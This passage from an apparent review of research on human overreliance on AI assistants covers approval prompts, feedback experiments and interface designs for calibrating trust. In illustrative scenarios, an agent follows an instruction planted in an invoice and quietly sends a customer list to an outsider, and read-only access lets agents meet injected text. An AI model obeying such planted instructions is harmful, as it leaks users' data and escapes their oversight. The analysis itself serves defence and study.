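| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Users' own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Standing rules gave the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approval of every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this gap was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also did not clearly save time. When Yan included the time spent setting the rules, participants who used them took about 13 seconds less than those who approved every action, but the interval ran from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds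 more.

The main reason is that most of the rules still required a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The "ask" rules alone would only have made this design about as protective as asking users to approve every action. If participants with standing rules had approved the 199 prompted actions at the other group's rate of 40.3%, about 95 of the 245 actions (39%) would have gone ahead. Instead, 148 (60%) did, because these participants approved a far larger share of the actions they were asked about. The most cautious people avoiding prompts by choosing "never" doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 60% is a share of all 245 actions, including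 those the "never" rules blocked.

Yan doesn't establish what caused the extra approvals. The number of prompts doesn't explain them, because the group that answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions. People who have just set rules may feel that a safeguard is already in place, or may take a question from the assistant as a sign that it is careful, but the study didn't test either idea. Chance differences between small groups may also have contributed. Some of the standing-rules group joined later, without random assignment, although the original randomised sample showed a similar gap.

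"Ask" probably looked like the cautious choice, and it was reasonable for people who didn't know what would come up that day. A rule never to send messages would have blocked the dinner reply they wanted the assistant to send. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have stopped both overreaching actions without blocking anything useful. Some participants had answered "never" to questions about similar actions before the task, but later set an "ask" rule. When prompted, they approved 24 of the 56 matching actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

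### Why Anthropic's testers refused so much less often

When every action required their approval, Yan's participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. The table shows that the experiments differed in several ways at once. The table also includes Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt for comparison.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
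|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 20 volunteers |
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Participants' job | A coding task | Supervising an assistant | Reviewing requests |
| Prompt | A command | A plain description of the action | A short description of the action |
| Bad requests approved | 86.4% | 40.3% | 55.0% |

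Bad requests were much rarer in Anthropic's study. Someone who has seen forty harmless prompts can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, which would move c towards acceptance even if d′ stayed the same. This probably explains part of the gap, but the refusal rate was only 17% early in a session, when testers had seen fewer harmless prompts, which suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Frequent bad requests don't guarantee vigilance. In the app-store experiment, refusals fell even though more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. None of these experiments varied only how common bad requests were, which Hossain and colleagues recommend as a next step.

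The wording of prompts may matter as well. Yan's prompts stated the consequence in ordinary language, for example "Read your recent bank transactions", and put the technical name behind an icon. The effect of a short shell command can be hard to see. Anthropic calls its commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to recognise. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding the exact details of an action reduced unsafe approvals, so technical detail isn't always an obstacle.

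The people with no software background did better, so a lack of expertise can't explain the gap. Familiarity might explain it, if professional testers have clicked through so many prompts at work that they no longer read them. But a professional tester isn't necessarily an experienced developer, and Anthropic doesn't report results by experience.

The participants' job may be the most important difference. Yan told people to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new employee, so judging its actions was their only task. Anthropic's testers had to produce code, and each prompt interrupted them. In an earlier experiment, people disregarded 80% of security messages that interrupted them, for example while they were typing, but 36% of those that came at a quieter moment, such as while a page loaded. Everyday use of an agent is closer to Anthropic's study in this respect, because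 people delegate a task to get on with something else.

The bad requests also differed, which makes the gap more striking. A participant who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls to 32%. It is harder to think of a good reason to approve a clearly dangerous command, unless the tester assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

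### How practitioners decide which prompts to read

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only part of a request, such as the name of the file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

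Most practitioners pay more attention to requests that seem risky. About three-quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. When the agent works in an isolated environment, 82.2% are more willing to grant permission. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, because a developer who approves file searches quickly and reads deletions carefully may catch more problems than one who spends two seconds on every request. But it works only if users can see the danger at a glance, and the request to send report.csv to the right auditor would look routine.

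Deadlines and repetition weaken these habits. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing and shipped the result because it worked in a test. Another said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a user's settled preference, as a system that learns from past clicks might.

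Users probably check permission requests less carefully than they report. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and the artificial setting of that test probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The survey respondents were volunteers, some from online communities about AI agents, and may care about permissions more than most developers do. Their answers are better evidence of which requests people consider risky than of how many bad requests they would stop.

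They may also misjudge some of those risks. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This is reasonable because an agent that can only read can't delete anything, but reading is also how an agent encounters the planted text in a prompt injection. If a developer has already given the agent standing permission to send data out, he may approve a request to read a web page and not be asked again before the agent sends a file outside the company.

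## Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

A user who accepts output they shouldn't have may still learn from the consequences. Suppose an assistant adds up a month's invoices incorrectly. The employee compares the total with the bank statement, finds a £400 gap, traces it to the assistant and checks its sums from then on. Learning this way requires that a user relies on the tool, that an outcome follows, and that she sees it, attributes it to the tool and changes how she uses the tool. If any of these steps fails, she learns nothing or learns the wrong thing.

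### Why leaks teach users so little

Now suppose the assistant gets the total right but also follows an instruction hidden in one of the invoices and sends the customer list to an outside address. The employee finishes ten minutes early. Three months later some of the customers receive convincing fake bills, and the company suspects a delivery firm that hackers broke into that winter. The employee never hears about any of this, so she learns only that the assistant saves time.

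She felt the convenience at once, while the harm came late, fell on other people and had another plausible cause. If the thief had never used the list, there would have been no harm to notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe similar obstacles to learning from AI advice in general in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Results may take years to appear, as with career advice, or depend on many other things, as with a job application. People also tend to ask about subjects they don't know well, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot.

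Misplaced distrust can last because people stop using the tool. An employee who gives up on an assistant after a bad first week won't find out if a later version is better.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

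Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, usually for a minute or two, and answered again. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

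| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after an adviser that was always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of the last question | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of the last question | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students, sure of the last question; conversations | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversations | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hints instead of conversations | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
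| 3: one-line hints | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: 263 adults, mostly sure of the last question; AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the second experiment, without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third assigned feedback at random, and it produced the same pattern. The 10-point gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

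In the third experiment, participants started the fifth conversation with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. Among those who had seen the adviser prove right four times, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same good adviser but no feedback. Feedback taught participants how far to trust the adviser, but it didn't help them judge the answer in front of them. A good record shifts c towards acceptance, which helps only while the adviser is right. Summer Yue likewise moved her email agent to her main inbox because it had worked well for weeks.

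Participants without feedback could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants went with the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted some of its wrong answers were no warier of it at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but, without confirmation from someone else, not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

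Even with feedback, knowing that an adviser was bad didn't always stop people from following it. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still switched to its last answer. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, rating honest error 5.7 out of 7 as an explanation and deliberate instruction to mislead 5.9. That distinction would matter a great deal with an agent, because one that makes mistakes needs more checking, but one that is following a stranger's planted instructions needs to be disconnected.

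### AI advisers and human advisers

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 263 people made decisions and another 123 acted as human advisers. Across all five conversations, decision-makers ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but it may have more to do with the quality of the arguments. The human advisers had no special knowledge, and in about half of their conversations they had to argue against the answer they had first given themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and although 94% of the people who had the AI recognised it, those who had a human were split almost evenly between thinking it was a human and thinking it was an AI. The result doesn't show that an employee would believe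 an AI assistant over a knowledgeable colleague.

The AI adviser was right in half of the final conversations, which allows an estimate of how well people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They switched to its answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ (a measure of this ability) of about 0.4. With human advisers, they switched 65% and 33% of the time, a d′ of about 0.8. The difference between AI and human advisers wasn't statistically significant, but a wrong answer is plausibly harder to recognise when it is argued fluently.

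Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. The AI won 83% of disagreements in first conversations, before it had any record, so trust clearly started high. The evidence that a good record doesn't increase trust is weaker. The rise to 90% by the last conversation wasn't significant, but the AI had been right more often in the first conversations than in the last, which inflated the starting figure. Against a fairer baseline, the rise was from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04).

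The experiments each took place in one sitting, with short reasoning questions and no reward for right answers, and every result without feedback comes from students at one American university. Employees might take more care over a contract. Feedback in the experiments was either immediate and certain or absent, whereas at work it is often late and partial. The adviser was also never right, which made it easy to learn not to trust it. If an assistant gave a wrong answer one time in 50, about 90% of people would see no mistakes in five conversations (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), so most of them would conclude from feedback that it was always right.

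### Early mistakes, late mistakes and unseen ones

When users can see a mistake for themselves, its timing and severity affect how much trust they lose. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch a classifier label 14 images. Participants played either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. Some saw no mistakes. The rest saw the classifier flag one harmless image, an error that was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

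Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. A mild mistake in the same place left it at 3.35. It is reasonable to trust a tool less after a mistake that could have killed people, but the timing of a single mistake is little evidence of the tool's quality unless the tool is getting worse. Some participants who saw the mistake first said that the correct labels afterwards improved their opinion of the tool. One went from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool". People can therefore get over a poor first impression, at least when they can see the later successes. However, these participants had to view the other 13 images, whereas an employee who met the same mistake on the first day could close the program.

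Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, so the trust of people who saw a late mistake had no time to recover, though it might have done so after another ten images. The evidence that military users react more strongly is also weak. Particular groups differed significantly from each other only in the military setting, but the setting had no significant effect overall, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

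Participants in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues had much less to learn from. They saw the AI system's prediction, a score for its reliability and a heatmap, but never found out whether a lesion was cancerous. Those who best estimated the system's accuracy could win a £1.50 bonus. Ventura and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that calibration would improve over the 15 cases, but they found no evidence that it did. Their case-by-case model of calibration didn't produce reliable estimates, so they may have missed a small improvement. The examples in the introduction seemed to have little effect on first impressions, as confident and unconfident predictions led to about the same trust.

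Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's ratings were during the task, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But the set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, and much of the 31% may come from how the researchers measured calibration, which was as the gap between trust and accuracy. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100 whatever they saw. The gap would be zero for people who saw the tool get 70% of cases right and 10 points for people who saw it get 60% right, even though nobody had noticed the difference.

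### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Experiments like these last less than an hour, and people use agents for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Anthropic published it in February, when the program still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

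One interpretation is that people grow complacent and stop checking because nothing has visibly gone wrong, much as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. The interruptions support this view, because someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

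The reasons for the interruptions are less reassuring about security. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of the five most common categories is about a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Both interpretations would be right if developers watch closely for code that doesn't work but don't check where the agent is sending data.

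The two trends may also have more ordinary causes. Users who turn off approvals can no longer stop an action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users might have turned on auto-approval early regardless of experience.

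Some of the extra trust may have been a correct response to a better tool. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But that success rate measures whether Claude finished the job, so it isn't a reason to be less careful about data protection.

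To distinguish complacency from monitoring, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and know which actions were harmful. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in auto-approved sessions, then compare the share each person stopped in their tenth session and their five-hundredth. That share would fall if people were growing complacent, but hold steady or rise if they had switched to monitoring, in which case they would also interrupt soon after the planted action. The researchers would also have to count interruptions of safe actions, because a user who interrupts more of everything hasn't become better at spotting danger.

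Even an attentive user can notice a mistake too late to stop it. Deleting a large folder may take long enough for someone to interrupt it, but an email is sent at once. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API (the service other companies use to build on its models) are irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

### What 300 uses without a failure show

A user who has stopped checking may defend the decision by pointing out that the tool has never failed. Suppose it has worked 300 times in a row. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution to

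(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

Under the statistical rule of three, a tool that has been used n times without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For an employee who has checked 300 sums and found no errors, that limit is about 1%, which is a good reason to trust the tool's arithmetic. It may not be enough for a company whose 1,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, because a 1% failure rate would mean 200 failures a day.

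The calculation also assumes that the user would notice every failure and that every use gave the tool a chance to fail. Neither assumption holds for security. If users would notice only one leak in ten, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (300 × 0.1), or about 10%. Only uses that involved an attack show how well the tool resists attacks.

| What happened in the 300 uses | What the clean record still allows |
|---|---|
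| The user would have noticed any failure | Up to about 1% of uses fail |
| The user would have noticed one leak in ten | Up to about 10% of uses leak data |
| One document contained a planted instruction, and the user would have noticed if it had worked | Up to 95% of such attacks succeed |
| No document contained a planted instruction | Any success rate, up to 100% |

Past uses must also resemble future ones for experience to correct misplaced trust. Processing 300 invoices from the same honest supplier is closer to one test than to 300, and it provides little evidence of how the agent will handle an invoice from a stranger. The tool's vendor may have replaced the model since most of those invoices were processed, or an administrator may have given the agent access to more files. Attacks also don't occur at random, because attackers can study a popular agent, find an instruction that works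 and send it to thousands of companies in one morning, including those where the agent has run for a year without trouble.

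## Interface changes that improve calibration, and their costs

Users learn little about rare failures from experience, so designers have tried to help them judge each output as it arrives. An interface change can reduce overreliance either by helping users tell good outputs from bad, which raises d′, or by making them accept fewer outputs, good or bad, which only moves c. A permanent banner warning that AI makes mistakes would probably just make people more reluctant to accept outputs, as the bare test page did with Ana.

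### Making people think first

Some interfaces add steps, called cognitive forcing functions, that make users think before they see or accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people pause before acting on a first impression.

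In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI adviser identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some versions of the interface showed its advice at once, with an explanation. Others made people ask for the advice, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds.

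When the adviser picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it at once, compared with 48% if the interface made them think first. But the groups chose the right ingredient about equally often overall (56% and 57%), so the group made to think first must have done slightly worse when the adviser was right. The table shows what those averages imply for 100 meals.

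| | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 25) | 16 | 12 |
| Right suggestions not followed (of 75) | 21 | 25 |
| Right ingredient chosen (of 100) | 56 | 57 |
| d′ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| c | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Forced thinking seems to have made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but also more reluctant to accept any of it. They followed four fewer bad suggestions and missed about four more good ones. The figures for missed suggestions, d′ and c are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the rise in missed suggestions could be due to chance.

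Forced thinking also undid only part of the harm. On meals where the AI gave wrong advice, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those made to think first and 8% for those who saw the advice at once. Forced thinking mainly helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, whose share of fully correct decisions on these meals rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

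Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, always giving their own answer first. Participants gave up 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right.

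Ghosh and colleagues tested forced thinking with a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

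People who answered the assumption questions missed the fewest planted errors, and people who answered the what-if questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance, so the main comparison doesn't show that assumption questions reduced overreliance compared with no questions, although the abstract says they "most effectively reduced overreliance". The assumption group also wrongly rejected the fewest sound plans, but the differences in underreliance were not significant.

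A further analysis, which adjusts for the task and participants' traits, reports lower odds of accurate feedback in the assumption group than in the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But its results reverse the raw order of all four groups. They also show plans with planted errors as easier to judge than sound ones, when the raw figures show the opposite. A likely explanation is that the published odds are for mistakes but were labelled as odds for correct answers. If so, the assumption questions improved accuracy relative to the control, rather than reducing it as the published labels imply.

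Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions could help. Some participants had skipped the plan and gone straight to the draft. The questions prompted them to return to the plan, and often to the source document, where they could find evidence about that particular output. A wait or a general warning doesn't provide such evidence.

### Confidence displays and measured reliability

A confidence figure beside each answer could help users decide which answers to check more carefully. One interface in Buçinca's experiment displayed the adviser's confidence whenever it was low, but people who used it did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only an explanation.

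Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose when people could see the AI's confidence alongside their own (p = 0.004), while their stated trust in the AI hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if the display helped people choose when to rely on the AI. Questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.30). Only 18 people used each version, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

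No display can help much if the confidence figure doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two assistants each get 80 of 100 answers right. The first reports 80% confidence every time. The second reports 95% on 75 answers, of which 71 are right, and 36% on the other 25, of which 9 are right. Both assistants' figures are accurate on average. But a user who checks the second assistant's 25 doubtful answers will find 16 of its 20 mistakes, while checking 25 of the first assistant's answers at random would find about five.

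*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models carried out tasks as agents, then rated their confidence in the result. In recent models, average confidence matched the success rate noticeably better. Recent models were also better at giving their successes higher ratings than their failures on simulated customer service. They were not noticeably better at this on a broader set of tasks that involved web browsing and handling files, and some of the newest models were worse. An agent's stated confidence may therefore be useful for one kind of work and misleading for another.

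The alternative is to measure how an agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored how consistently the agent succeeded or failed:

consistency on a task = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Even current models had only modest scores. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

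A designer could display the results of such tests, for example as "completed tasks like this in 46 of 50 trials". Unlike stated confidence, that figure doesn't depend on the model's judgement of itself. It could help an employee decide which tasks to delegate, but not identify which of the agent's results were failures. Rabanser's team didn't test such a display on users. They also left out deliberate attacks, so a high score on their measures wouldn't show that an agent resists prompt injection.

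### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

An explanation gives users something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Buçinca's experiment, everyone who received suggestions also received explanations, and those who saw the two together still followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. Chen and colleagues compared written explanations with visual ones, but their paper contradicts itself about which kind improved accuracy.

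The evidence for showing sources is more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports studies of how people respond to explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a language model's answers. Sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and increased appropriate reliance on correct ones. This suggests that sources helped people tell the two apart, because a display that only made people warier would have lowered reliance on both. The paper predicts no such benefit from junk sources or broken links. Participants in Ding's experiment also rarely checked the links, so sources may help less in everyday use.

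Inconsistent answers can help users calibrate their trust because they reveal unreliability that a single fluent answer hides. If an assistant gives the notice period in a contract as 30 days, then as 60 when an employee asks again, she knows she must check the contract. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes an experiment by Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues in which showing people several answers that could conflict reduced overreliance and improved their understanding. Most products display one answer, so users have to ask again to discover any disagreement.

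Matching answers from a model are weaker evidence that it is right than conflicting answers are that it is wrong. Two conflicting notice periods can't both be right, but a model that has misread the clause may give the same wrong figure every time. If users treated repetition as proof, showing them several matching answers would make them more likely to accept that kind of mistake.

### A display of verified claims

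Other displays show what a person or tool has already checked. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested one on 81 people. Each participant read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. One summary appeared as plain text, one had a banner saying AI made it, and one had a panel that listed sources and showed how many of its claims had support, such as "5/5". Some summaries were true, while others included facts the researchers had invented, such as a "Hua Dynasty", in the same scholarly tone.

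| Display | Average rating of false summaries | Average rating of true summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The panel raised ratings of true summaries and lowered ratings of false ones, so it didn't just make people suspicious. But the researchers supplied the panel's contents, which were always correct. True summaries had strong verification and false ones had none, so participants could have rated the summaries well without reading the text. The result shows that people believe such a panel and act on it, so its accuracy is very important.

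The experiment also confounded display format with topic. Only a third of the participants saw the panel with a false summary, and that summary was always about matcha. The true summary in plain text was always about quantum computing, while the true summaries with labels were about silk or matcha. This weakens the finding that readers of plain text couldn't tell truth from fabrication, because the true and false texts they rated were about different topics.

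Zhang and colleagues argue that AI labels penalise accurate text as well as false text, but in their own ratings, true summaries scored higher with the label than without it. They cite an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy even of true news headlines. A label with that effect creates unwarranted distrust, because it shows who or what wrote a claim, not whether the claim is right.

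### When the verification is wrong

Every panel Zhang's participants saw was correct, but Zhang's team also tested software that could fill one in automatically. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives more weight to reputable sites whose text matches the claim. It then lowers the score if five versions of the answer contradict one another.

The software could barely tell true answers from false ones. It was tested on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 41 of which a second model had judged false. It gave a randomly chosen true answer a better score than a randomly chosen false one about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting sources without the consistency check did no better than chance (47%), partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The consistency check alone did best, at 60%.

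An invented example shows what this could mean for users. Suppose that people accept 80% of the answers a panel marks as verified and 30% of the others. With a perfect panel, they would accept 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones. Now suppose that the panel marks 53.5% of true answers as verified and 46.5% of false ones. Then

share of true answers accepted = 0.535 × 80% + 0.465 × 30% ≈ 57%

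share of false answers accepted = 0.465 × 80% + 0.535 × 30% ≈ 53%

Their d′ would fall from about 1.4 to 0.1. Some of them might have done better without a panel, if they had then read the text more carefully. A panel that is usually right could also be dangerous when it is wrong, because users would have good reason to stop checking.

The check could also cause underreliance by making accurate answers look unverified, because recent news and topics that few websites cover may have little support online. It is also slow, taking an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider too long for live chat.

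### Checkpoints that one click can satisfy

A tool that relies on people to verify its work may record checks that nobody made. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers review the scientific literature. CoSLR won't continue until the user has approved its search terms and selected the papers, and the user is also expected to validate the final report. But the user can pass each checkpoint with one confirmation, without reading anything.

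Sixty-three people, mostly from software engineering, used the tool for about 15 minutes and rated its usability at 3.78 out of 5 on average. Asked separately how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 gave a 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint and 19 gave a 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept unchecked summaries.

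That conclusion goes a little further than the question, because trusting a summary isn't the same as putting it into a published review. The study didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so some of the high ratings may be justified. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the checkpoints made people more or less careful. It does show that people can find a tool easy to use, pass through its mandatory checks and still feel little need to verify its output.

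Islam and colleagues suggest making checkpoints more demanding where an error could do more damage. Before accepting a final report, for example, a user might have to open a cited paper or check particular claims against it. A single click would be enough for less important stages. The stricter checks would direct people's attention to evidence about the output, as Ghosh's assumption questions did, but CoSLR's developers haven't tested the idea yet.

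### Presenting security-sensitive code differently

Programmers face a similar problem when an assistant presents routine code and security-critical code in the same way. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports on sessions in which developers worked with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One developer asked it for a feature to let people update their profiles. The code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed someone else's profile by sending a different ID. The developer noticed the flaw, but others with more experience missed security problems in their own sessions.

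The other developer who caught an unstated problem did so by asking the assistant, once the code worked, whether any security concerns remained. The assistant pointed out the risk of attacks that flood a service with traffic, which he hadn't considered. An assistant could run this check automatically, with little effort from the user, though the model might again miss a flaw it missed when writing the code.

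*From Preventive to Reactive* proposes that assistants presenting security-sensitive code show alternative versions, state the code's assumptions and give a confidence signal where misplaced trust would do the most harm. For the profile feature, a note might read "assumes that the sender is the account owner". This gives the developer a specific assumption to check, which a general reminder to think about security does not.

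The study didn't test these ideas, but it cites a related experiment by Serafini and colleagues. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions from a doctored version of ChatGPT, such as an outdated way of storing passwords, and security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code. Determining whether such prompts help developers tell secure code from insecure code would also require measuring how much secure code they led developers to reject. If an assistant flags sensitive code but misses a dangerous section, a developer might take the missing flag as a sign that the section is safe.

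### Better decisions and lower ratings

People don't always like the designs that help them. Participants in Buçinca's experiment rated the system as more complex when it made them think first (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again, but these differences weren't significant. Participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse on the meals where the adviser was wrong.

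Users can also misjudge which design helps. In Ghosh's study, people who had to answer both kinds of question found them more helpful than people who answered only one kind, but they were not significantly better at judging the plans. The radiologists in Tang's experiment likewise preferred a display that left them less accurate.

This gives suppliers a reason to remove the added effort. If a company tried two versions of an assistant for a month, it would see that customers preferred the faster one. It might never learn about the errors that the slower one had prevented, especially leaks. Customers who choose software after a short trial would also encourage the company to offer the faster version.

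Removing a step isn't always wrong, though, because extra effort has a real cost. Take the earlier 100 meals and suppose that each suggestion involves a 30-second wait, or 50 minutes in all. The wait prevents about four bad acceptances but loses about four good suggestions. It is worthwhile only if

4 × cost of accepting a bad suggestion > 4 × cost of missing a good one + 50 minutes

If missing a good suggestion loses the user one minute, the wait is justified only when accepting a bad one would lose them more than 13.5 minutes. A clumsy sentence in a draft wouldn't meet that threshold, but sending a confidential file to a stranger easily would. This supports Islam's case for using demanding checks only where errors are serious.

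Users don't object to every check. Some of Islam's participants asked for more and clearer checkpoints, and several wanted to see which papers the tool had used for each statement. They may have disliked the effort itself less than steps that got in their way without helping them check anything.

### Whether the benefits last

These experiments were too short to show whether people keep using the new designs well. Buçinca's participants spent about 15 minutes on the task and Ghosh's about an hour, while Zhang's rated only three summaries. Students in the app-store experiment became much less careful within three weeks, so the benefits of these designs may not last.

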